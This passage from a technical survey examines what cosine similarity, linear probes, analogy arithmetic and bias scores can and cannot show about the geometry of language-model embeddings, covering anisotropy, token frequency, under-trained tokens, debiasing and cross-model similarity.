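for every context $s$. This equation contains only probabilities, so two models with the same probabilities must agree on whether it holds.

In the paper's version of linear probing, one adds a question such as "Is the text written in English?" to a text, and the model gives probabilities for "yes" and "no". The model has the linear property if a linear probe can reproduce those probabilities from the representation of the text without the question. Under suitable conditions, this property is also shared by either all equivalent models or none. For an ordinary probe on the final representation, this is because a probe with weights $Aw$ in the transformed model gives the same scores as a probe with weights $w$ in the original, since $(Aw) \cdot (A^{-\top}\lambda)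 = w \cdot \lambda$.

The conditions matter because a representation may contain components that don't affect the predictions. Those components could differ in any way between two equivalent models, so a probe that relied on them might work on only one. The theorem also requires exactly equal probabilities and a shared vocabulary, which separately trained models rarely have.

Marconato and colleagues note that parallel patterns often appear in two-dimensional plots of trained models, even though large distortions in the unused components could hide these patterns without changing any prediction. They suggest that the training algorithm or the architecture may favour models without such distortions.

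Yao, Li and Liu generalize this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (September 2026). They argue that any claim about linear representation should state which transformations of the vectors it treats as new descriptions of the same representation. The table gives examples based on their audit of common measurements. Shifting all the vectors together changes none of these measurements.

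| Claim about | Survives any invertible matrix | Survives rotation and uniform scaling | Survives rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two differences are parallel | yes | yes | yes |
| Whether a linear probe with a constant term can separate two classes | yes | yes | yes |
| The cosine between two differences | no | yes | yes |
| Which vectors are nearest by distance | no | yes | yes |
| The distance between two vectors | no | no | yes |

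Adding the same vector to every row of an embedding matrix can change the cosine between two rows, but not the cosine between two differences of rows. The angle between a probe's direction and a difference between class averages can also change. If an invertible matrix $A$ changes the representations from $h$ to $Ah$, the difference $v$ becomes $Av$, but the probe's weights $w$ become $A^{-\top}w$.

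Yao and colleagues add that the answer depends on where in the model one measures. Attention compares a "query" vector from one token with a "key" vector from another by their dot product. In a standard attention head, one can multiply all the keys by an invertible matrix and the queries by its inverse transpose without changing the model's output. Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, restricts which matrices will work but still allows some. This multiplication can change the cosines between keys, which KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, uses to choose which tokens to discard. KeyDiff could therefore discard different tokens in two equivalent versions of the same model. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works, but they do dispute that these cosines explain the model's computation.

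Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model's embedding matrix are facts about that model, but they say a researcher must show that the same angles appear with other random seeds before drawing a broader conclusion. This demand seems reasonable, and it is easier to meet for small models than for large ones that a laboratory trains only once.

### Anisotropy and dominant components

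In 2019 Ethayarajh measured the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. In GPT-2's last layer, almost any two words had a cosine near 1, although one would expect the average to be close to zero. Researchers call such a space anisotropic, and many pictured all its vectors inside a narrow cone.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of this effect to a few components. A cosine is a sum with one term per component, so they measured each component's contribution by averaging its term over 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They then removed the largest contributors and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. In the last two columns, 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none.

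| Model | Average cosine | Share from the top component | Prediction after removing 1 | After removing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| word2vec | 0.13 | 3% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 0.99 | 0.95 |

XLNet, another transformer from 2019, is the most extreme case. In its final layer, one component averages 180, while the other 767 average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The large component adds $180^2 = 32{,}400$ to a typical vector's squared length, and the others together add about 460. Even if two tokens had nothing else in common, their cosine would be about $32{,}400 / 32{,}860 = 0.99$.

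The components that dominate the cosine can have little effect on the model's predictions. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet, the next-token probabilities barely changed. In BERT, the gap between their influence on the cosine and on predictions was smaller. These components mostly respond to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine between two tokens in the first position was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

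They recommend standardising each component by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought cosines closer to human similarity ratings in every layer of all four models except the early layers of BERT. Earlier studies had found that word meaning seems to fade in the last layers, but after standardisation those layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones. Subtracting the average alone was often enough, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant components also vary a lot.

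Standardising removes the effect of shifting the space or rescaling its components, but it makes cosines depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the whole space changes the components' standard deviations, and therefore the standardised cosines. Whitening avoids this because it also accounts for correlations between components.

Dominant components are mainly a problem in later layers. In the static embedding layers of GPT-2, BERT and XLNet, removing the top five components hardly changed the cosines, although it had a larger effect in RoBERTa. Among newer models, the input tables that *LLaCO* examined had average cosines close to zero, but Guha's mostly tied models had averages between 0.1 and 0.9. A high average cosine means that the vectors share a direction, and adding the same vector to every row of an output table doesn't change the predictions. In a tied table, part of the high average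 could therefore come from an offset that has no effect when the table is used for output.

Other work finds cosines informative in trained models. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, also split the cosine into a sum over components, but first used independent component analysis to find axes that are easier to interpret, so that each term measures how much of one kind of meaning two words share. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, argue that when a feature's values lie along a curve or surface in the space, cosines can reveal how far apart two values are along it. They tested the theory's main assumptions and predictions on text embeddings and on language models' activations.

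### Information in a vector's length

Cosine similarity divides each vector by its length, so it discards anything that length encodes. In an unembedding matrix, length affects the predictions. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (2, 0) and the final representation is (3, 0). The cosine between the two token vectors is 1, but the tokens' logits are 3 and 6, so the second token is about 20 times as probable as the first. In many word embeddings, length also varies with how common a word is.

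In *Probing with Noise*, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) measured how much information the length of a sentence vector carries. They made the sentence vectors by averaging GloVe vectors or BERT's final representations, then trained probes on Conneau and colleagues' ten tasks under several conditions. In one, they replaced each vector with a random vector of the same length, so only the length could help the probe. In another, they kept each vector's direction and made its length random.

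A probe given only the length of GloVe vectors predicted the number of words in a sentence with an AUC of 0.55, where chance is 0.5. On BERT, length alone gave an AUC of 0.56 for detecting two swapped words and 0.53 for detecting a noun or verb that didn't belong. On most other tasks, it did little or no better than chance. Randomising the length while keeping the direction lowered the AUC by at most about 0.01. Length therefore carries some information in these vectors, but the direction nearly always carries it too.

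### Sentence vectors that are close but behave differently

If cosine measured how much information two vectors share, vectors with a high cosine should do equally well on the same tasks. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, tested this with versions of BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Electra. They represented each sentence in three ways: as the average of its token vectors, as the vector of one random token, and as the vector of [CLS], a special token that stands for the whole sentence. They then trained linear probes for 216 tasks in grammar, meaning, discourse and reasoning.

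In Electra and DeBERTa, the [CLS] vector was almost orthogonal to the average vector, yet the two vectors performed about equally well on most types of task. In RoBERTa, all three vectors were close together, but their performance differed considerably. Nastase and Merlo conclude that the geometry of the space doesn't predict how well sentence embeddings perform.

Part of this result is unsurprising, because rotating a set of vectors by 90° would make every new vector orthogonal to the old one without affecting how well a linear probe could do. But rotation can't fully explain the result for Electra. Nastase and Merlo trained a network to detect a sentence's phrase structure from one kind of vector and tested it on the others. With Electra, the network still worked, so the three kinds of vector must encode this information in much the same way. A few large components that differ between the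 [CLS] and average vectors could produce the low cosine, as Timkey and van Schijndel's results suggest, but Nastase and Merlo didn't test this.

The experiment compares different vectors for the same sentence. People usually use cosine similarity to compare different sentences using the same kind of vector, and the experiment doesn't show whether sentences with similar meanings have a higher cosine than unrelated ones in that case.

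## What does an embedding matrix record besides meaning?

Even if the cosines in a trained embedding matrix were unique, two tokens could have a high cosine for reasons that have little to do with meaning. Training adjusts each token's row so that the model predicts text better. The row's final values depend on which words occur near the token, how often the token occurs and how the tokenizer splits words. These influences can mislead anyone who uses the matrix as evidence that a model understands analogies, holds a social bias or has a map of the world.

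### What a row learns from neighbouring words

Word2vec and GloVe learn only from how often words occur near each other. If $P_i$ is the probability of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together, their pointwise mutual information is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

This score is 0 if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they occur together more often. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) builds on an earlier result that word2vec-style models learn the strongest patterns in a table of these scores. With enough components, the dot product of two word vectors roughly equals the score for that pair. "Hot" and "cold" therefore get similar vectors, because they occur with many of the same words.

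*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) derives a related result for language models, which predict a token from a whole context. It uses a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word follows that context in the training data and 0 otherwise. After subtracting each column's average, the table's main patterns determine the geometry of the word vectors, and training learns the largest patterns first. With toy sentences about organisms, the largest pattern separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. The proof assumes that the vectors have at least as many components as the vocabulary has tokens. In large language models, the vectors have far fewer, so the result describes a tendency rather than the exact geometry of a real embedding matrix.

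### Rare tokens

In an untied input table, a row receives a training signal only when its token appears in the text. In an output table, every row changes at every step, because the softmax compares all the tokens. For a final representation $h$ and a learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent changes row $j$ to

$$u_j - \eta\,(p_j - y_j)\,h$$

where $p_j$ is the model's probability for token $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 if that token comes next and 0 if it doesn't. If a token never comes next, each step subtracts a multiple of $h$ from its row. All unused tokens drift in much the same direction, so they end up with high cosines even if they have nothing in common except being unused.

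Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used this effect to find tokens that rarely or never appeared in the training of 24 open models. In models with tied tables, they looked for rows close to the average row of tokens known to be unused. In models with separate tables, they looked for very short input rows, because weight decay shrinks a row that gets no other updates. They then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens and confirmed a token as under-trained if the model always gave it a probability below 1%.

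Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Many exist because the tokenizer was built from different text than the model was trained on. A Pythia model trained on the same data as its tokenizer had 14 confirmed tokens out of 993 candidates. OLMo 7B, which uses essentially the same tokenizer but different training data, had 178 confirmed tokens.

Frequency affects the embeddings of ordinary tokens as well as broken ones. In OLMo, both the length of the input rows and the direction of the output rows correlated strongly with how often tokens had appeared in training, from the rarest to the most common. Papadimitriou and Prince found that tokens of similar frequency rank moved closer together throughout Pythia's training. They also compared the final distances between words with the distances at random initialisation. Among the 1,000 most common words, only the top 100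 had lost all trace of their starting positions, so part of the geometry of less common words is left over from their random starting values.

### Frequent words and cosine similarity

Frequency can also distort comparisons between representations of words in context. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) took pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "You must carry your camping gear" and "Sound carries well over water". Experts had labelled whether the word had the same meaning in both. Zhou and colleagues computed the cosine between BERT's two representations of the word and predicted "same meaning" if it was above 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training pairs.

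For the most frequent tenth of the words, experts labelled 54% of the pairs as having the same meaning, but the cosine rule labelled only 25% that way. Frequent words also tend to have more senses, but the effect remained after Zhou and colleagues controlled for this. They suggest that it arises because BERT's representations of a frequent word are more spread out. The effect is moderate, with frequency alone explaining about 13% of the variation in cosine among pairs with the same meaning.

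Those are contextual representations from BERT's last four layers, so the result doesn't apply directly to rows of an embedding matrix. For static embeddings, *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) reports that words of similar frequency are closer together than their meanings justify. Frequency can make a cosine too low in one setting and too high in another, so no single correction will suit both. Zhou and colleagues added frequency to a linear model that predicted human similarity ratings from cosine, but this raised the share of variance explained only from 44.3% to 44.6%. According to the survey *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022), a later method corrects the underestimate for frequent words more successfully by discounting each vector's length according to the word's frequency.

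### Words without a row of their own

A tokenizer may split "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", so the embedding matrix has no row for the whole word. The model has to assemble the word's meaning in later layers. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) studies how this happens, mainly in Llama-2-7B.

They first took words that have their own row, such as "cats", and gave them to the model in pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At layer 15, the row closest to the last piece's representation was the original word's in more than 80% of cases. With misspelled words, the closest row was that of the correct spelling about 40% of the time.

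Words that the tokenizer always splits have no row in the embedding matrix to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues copied the representation of a word's last piece into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With representations from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the whole word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, the model failed to repeat the word with a representation from any layer. They suggest that the model may have no stored entry for these words, but it might also recognise a word and fail to spell it out from a single vector.

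Later layers also have to distinguish the meanings of a word that does have its own row, such as "May", which can be a month, a verb or a surname. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the model's representations of the twelve months form an increasingly regular circle from layer to layer, a change that the embedding matrix alone cannot show.

### Why "king − man + woman" gives "queen"

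Vector arithmetic is weaker evidence than it seems that the table stores relationships such as gender or tense as consistent directions, because the standard test excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that without this rule, the word nearest to the result was almost always one of those three. In questions of the form king − man + woman, the nearest word was the one in the position of "king" in 93% of cases and the one in the position of "woman" in another 5%.

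The exclusion can produce a correct answer even when the relationship has no consistent direction. Take these made-up vectors:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| debug | (1, 4) |
| debugging | (1, 5) |
| scream | (5, 1) |
| screaming | (5, 0) |
| table | (3, 4) |

Going from "debug" to "debugging" adds (0, 1), while going from "scream" to "screaming" adds the opposite, (0, −1). The calculation scream + debugging − debug gives (5, 2). Its cosine is 0.98 with "scream", 0.93 with "screaming" and 0.85 with "table". The test excludes "scream", so the answer is "screaming", which counts as a success.

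Linzen measured how much this matters by ignoring the relationship and returning the nearest neighbour of the word in the position of "scream". This was right 70% of the time for plurals, and even moving in the opposite direction was right 45% of the time. But across all 14 kinds of analogy, the full method scored 60%, while the nearest neighbour scored 24% and the best match to "scream" and "debugging" together scored 31%. So the closeness of related words explains a large part of the success, but not all of it.

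Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, tested analogy arithmetic on 40 kinds of relationship with GloVe and word2vec. The arithmetic worked best when the answer was close to the words in the question. With GloVe, accuracy was about 59% for inflections such as "follow" and "follows", but 8% for derived words such as "home" and "homeless". (The paper prints 0.59% and 0.08%, which are evidently proportions mislabeled as percentages.) Rogers and colleagues also mention that a trained classifier can recover some relationships that the arithmetic misses, so a failed analogy doesn't show that the information is absent.

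Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, defend the idea of consistent directions while rejecting the usual test. Let $b$ be the starting word, $b^*$ the correct answer, $o_a$ the difference between the first two words, and $o_b = b^* - b$. Then the dot product behind the analogy score is

$$(b + o_a)\cdot b^* = b \cdot b^* + o_a \cdot o_b + o_a \cdot b$$

Only $o_a \cdot o_b$ measures whether the two differences are parallel. In the example above, the three terms are 25, −1 and 1, so the similarity between "scream" and "screaming" determines the result. Fournier and colleagues found that this similarity was usually the largest term in real word vectors too.

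Parallel differences can also be misleading. If all countries are in one part of the space and all capitals in another, the difference between France and Beijing points in roughly the same direction as the difference between China and Paris. To test for a real "capital of" relationship, Fournier and colleagues compared correct pairs with shuffled ones and found that the differences for correct pairs were more parallel in several popular embeddings. Word vectors therefore encode some relationships as directions, but a correct answer to "king − man + woman" is poor evidence for any particular one.

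### Biased analogies

The same exclusion rule produced some of the best-known examples of gender bias. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) tested the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to…" on word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The standard method, which excludes the words in the question as answers, returned "homemaker". Without the exclusion, the result was "computer programmer", and the result for "he is to doctor as she is to…" changed from "nurse" to "doctor".

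This doesn't show that the vectors are unbiased. The unrestricted method repeats a word from the question in most analogies, including "man is to king as woman is to king", so an answer of "doctor" is almost as uninformative as "nurse". The unrestricted method's accuracy on the standard test was 21%, compared with 74% for the restricted method.

Researchers can also choose which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues describe a paper on racial and religious bias in which the queries were accidentally reversed, yet the reported examples still seemed to support the hypothesis. In a later version of the paper, one of the reported answers ranked 7,172nd on average.

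### Do bias scores predict behaviour?

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017, avoids searching for a single striking answer. It compares two sets of words $X$ and $Y$, such as male and female names, with two sets of attributes $A$ and $B$, such as career and family words. Each word gets a score

$$s(w) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b)$$

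and the test reports the difference between the average scores of $X$ and $Y$, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. The result is called $d$, and values above 0.8 count as large.

One way to try to remove gender bias from an embedding matrix is to delete a gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested two debiasing methods and found that they mostly hid the bias. The words no longer met the methods' own definition of bias, but the distances between supposedly neutral words still showed which ones had been stereotypically male or female. For example, after the edit, "nurse" may be no closer to "woman" than to "man" but still be close to "receptionist".

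Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, found something similar in BERT's representations. They used RLACE to remove gender bias from words that aren't explicitly gendered, then checked the result in three ways:

| Measure | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe | 99.95% | 48.7% |
| WEAT ($d$) | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Correlation between a word's original bias and its neighbours' | 0.638 | 0.601 |

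The probe no longer detected the bias, but the other two measures hardly changed. Levy and colleagues explain that those two measures can detect bias that isn't linear. This makes sense for the comparison with neighbours but not for WEAT, because WEAT's score $s(w)$ is a linear function of the vector once every vector has length 1. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a $d$ of 1.13 means that a linear classifier could use them to separate the two groups with about 75% accuracy. The probe and WEAT may have disagreed because they used different sets of words, or because only WEAT ignores the vectors' lengths.

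A bias score can describe an embedding matrix correctly and still fail to predict bias in a system built on it. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, compared WEAT scores with bias in the output of several applications, in more than one language. Higher scores went with more biased output only in very restricted settings, and in many cases there was no correlation or a negative one. The paper still recommends WEAT for studying bias in human texts, but advises against relying on it to measure bias in models.

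The two measurements often concerned different biases, which was part of the problem. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the application tests. The correlations were then moderate to high for coreference (working out whom a pronoun refers to), but still small or absent for hate speech detection. Even where WEAT was 0, the coreference system's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, differed by about 0.1 between the groups of sentences being compared.

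Studies of language models have also produced mixed results. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that a variant of WEAT correlated strongly with bias in predicting people's occupations from their biographies, but the study compared only five models. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined another internal measure that had correlated strongly with biased behaviour. The correlation disappeared ($r^2 = 0.025$) when the researchers computed the measure on a different dataset from the one used to test behaviour. A bias score is therefore more useful when it covers the same bias and the same kind of text as the application, but it doesn't replace testing the application itself. The title of *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) states a similar conclusion about decisions.

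### Maps and calendars from word counts

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama-2's representations of places and historical events, and recovered latitudes, longitudes and dates. Karkada and colleagues show that much simpler models, trained only on which words occur together, develop the same kind of structure, so the probe results alone don't show that Llama-2's layers build a map and a timeline.

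Their explanation begins with a regularity in text. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. A made-up example with four seasons shows why this leads to a circle. Suppose the association score is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. Subtracting the average of 0.5 leaves 0.5, 0 and −0.5. These vectors have exactly those dot products:

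| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Spring | (0.71, 0) |
| Summer | (0, 0.71) |
| Autumn | (−0.71, 0) |
| Winter | (0, −0.71) |

The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, although the calculation used only co-occurrence scores. More generally, Karkada and colleagues prove that if words are evenly spaced on a cycle and their association depends only on the distance between them, the components of their vectors are sine and cosine waves. The slowest waves usually have the largest weights, so plotting the first two components gives a circle. Years don't repeat, so they form an open curve.

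A linear probe can add these waves together to approximate a date or a coordinate, and each faster wave makes the approximation finer. The theory predicts that the squared error shrinks at least as fast as $r^{-1/D}$, where $r$ is the number of components the probe uses and $D$ is 1 for dates and 2 for maps. At that rate, halving the squared error takes twice as many components for dates and four times as many for maps.

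Karkada and colleagues found the predicted patterns for months, years and US states in word vectors trained on Wikipedia, and similar ones in large language models. They then deleted the scores between all pairs of months and recomputed the vectors. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because other words also depend on the season. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August".

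Probes that decode coordinates from Llama-2 are therefore weak evidence that its layers compute a map. A fairer test would run the same probes on static embeddings of the same places and count only how much better they do on Llama-2's layers. But a map that comes from word counts still contains real geography, and a model could use it. Karkada and colleagues cite work in which language models use similar curved structures, for example to determine where to break a line of text. Showing that Llama-2 uses its map would require interventions like those on the Othello model.

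### Structure that appears early and across models

Despite these influences, embedding matrices contain a good deal of linguistic structure. Papadimitriou and Prince compared distances between rows with human similarity ratings and grammatical categories at 339 checkpoints of Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B. Agreement with one set of human ratings was close to its final level within 10,000 training steps, out of more than 140,000 for Pythia. In Pythia, agreement with parts of speech and verb classes peaked at around 15% of training and then fell slightly, while in OLMo, agreement with parts of speech kept rising.

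The rows kept moving long after that. In Pythia, the pairs that drew closest together later in training were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals. Papadimitriou and Prince suggest that the model was learning what these words mean, since a noun and its plural mean nearly the same thing. But they acknowledge that their method can't fully separate frequency from the other properties they measured.

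Different models also learn similar tables. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) computed the cosines between all pairs of 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlated these cosines across models with the same tokenizer. The correlations were high within the GPT-2 family and between the output tables of Llama 3 models. This is evidence that training tends to produce similar angles even though the predictions alone don't determine them.

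The correlations were low, however, for Gemma 2 models and for the input tables of Llama 3 models that keep separate input and output tables. Agreement may not extend to models from different families. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2023 finding by Wen-Yi and Mimno that the geometry of input embeddings differs between families. A high correlation also does not show that the models share only meaning, because models with the same tokenizer and similar training data also share token frequencies, which would make some of their cosines agree.

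Lee and colleagues used the similarity between output tables to transfer steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its representations. They used 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map $A$ from a smaller model's unembedding vectors to a larger model's. To transfer a steering vector $v$ from the smaller model, they added a multiple of $Av$ to the larger model's representations. Steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters worked in the 8-billion-parameter model, although the models' representations have different numbers of components. The transfer is weaker evidence of shared angles than the correlations are, because $A$ can stretch the space as well as rotate it. But it also shows that researchers can use the relationship between the tables to change a model's behaviour, which the correlations don't show.
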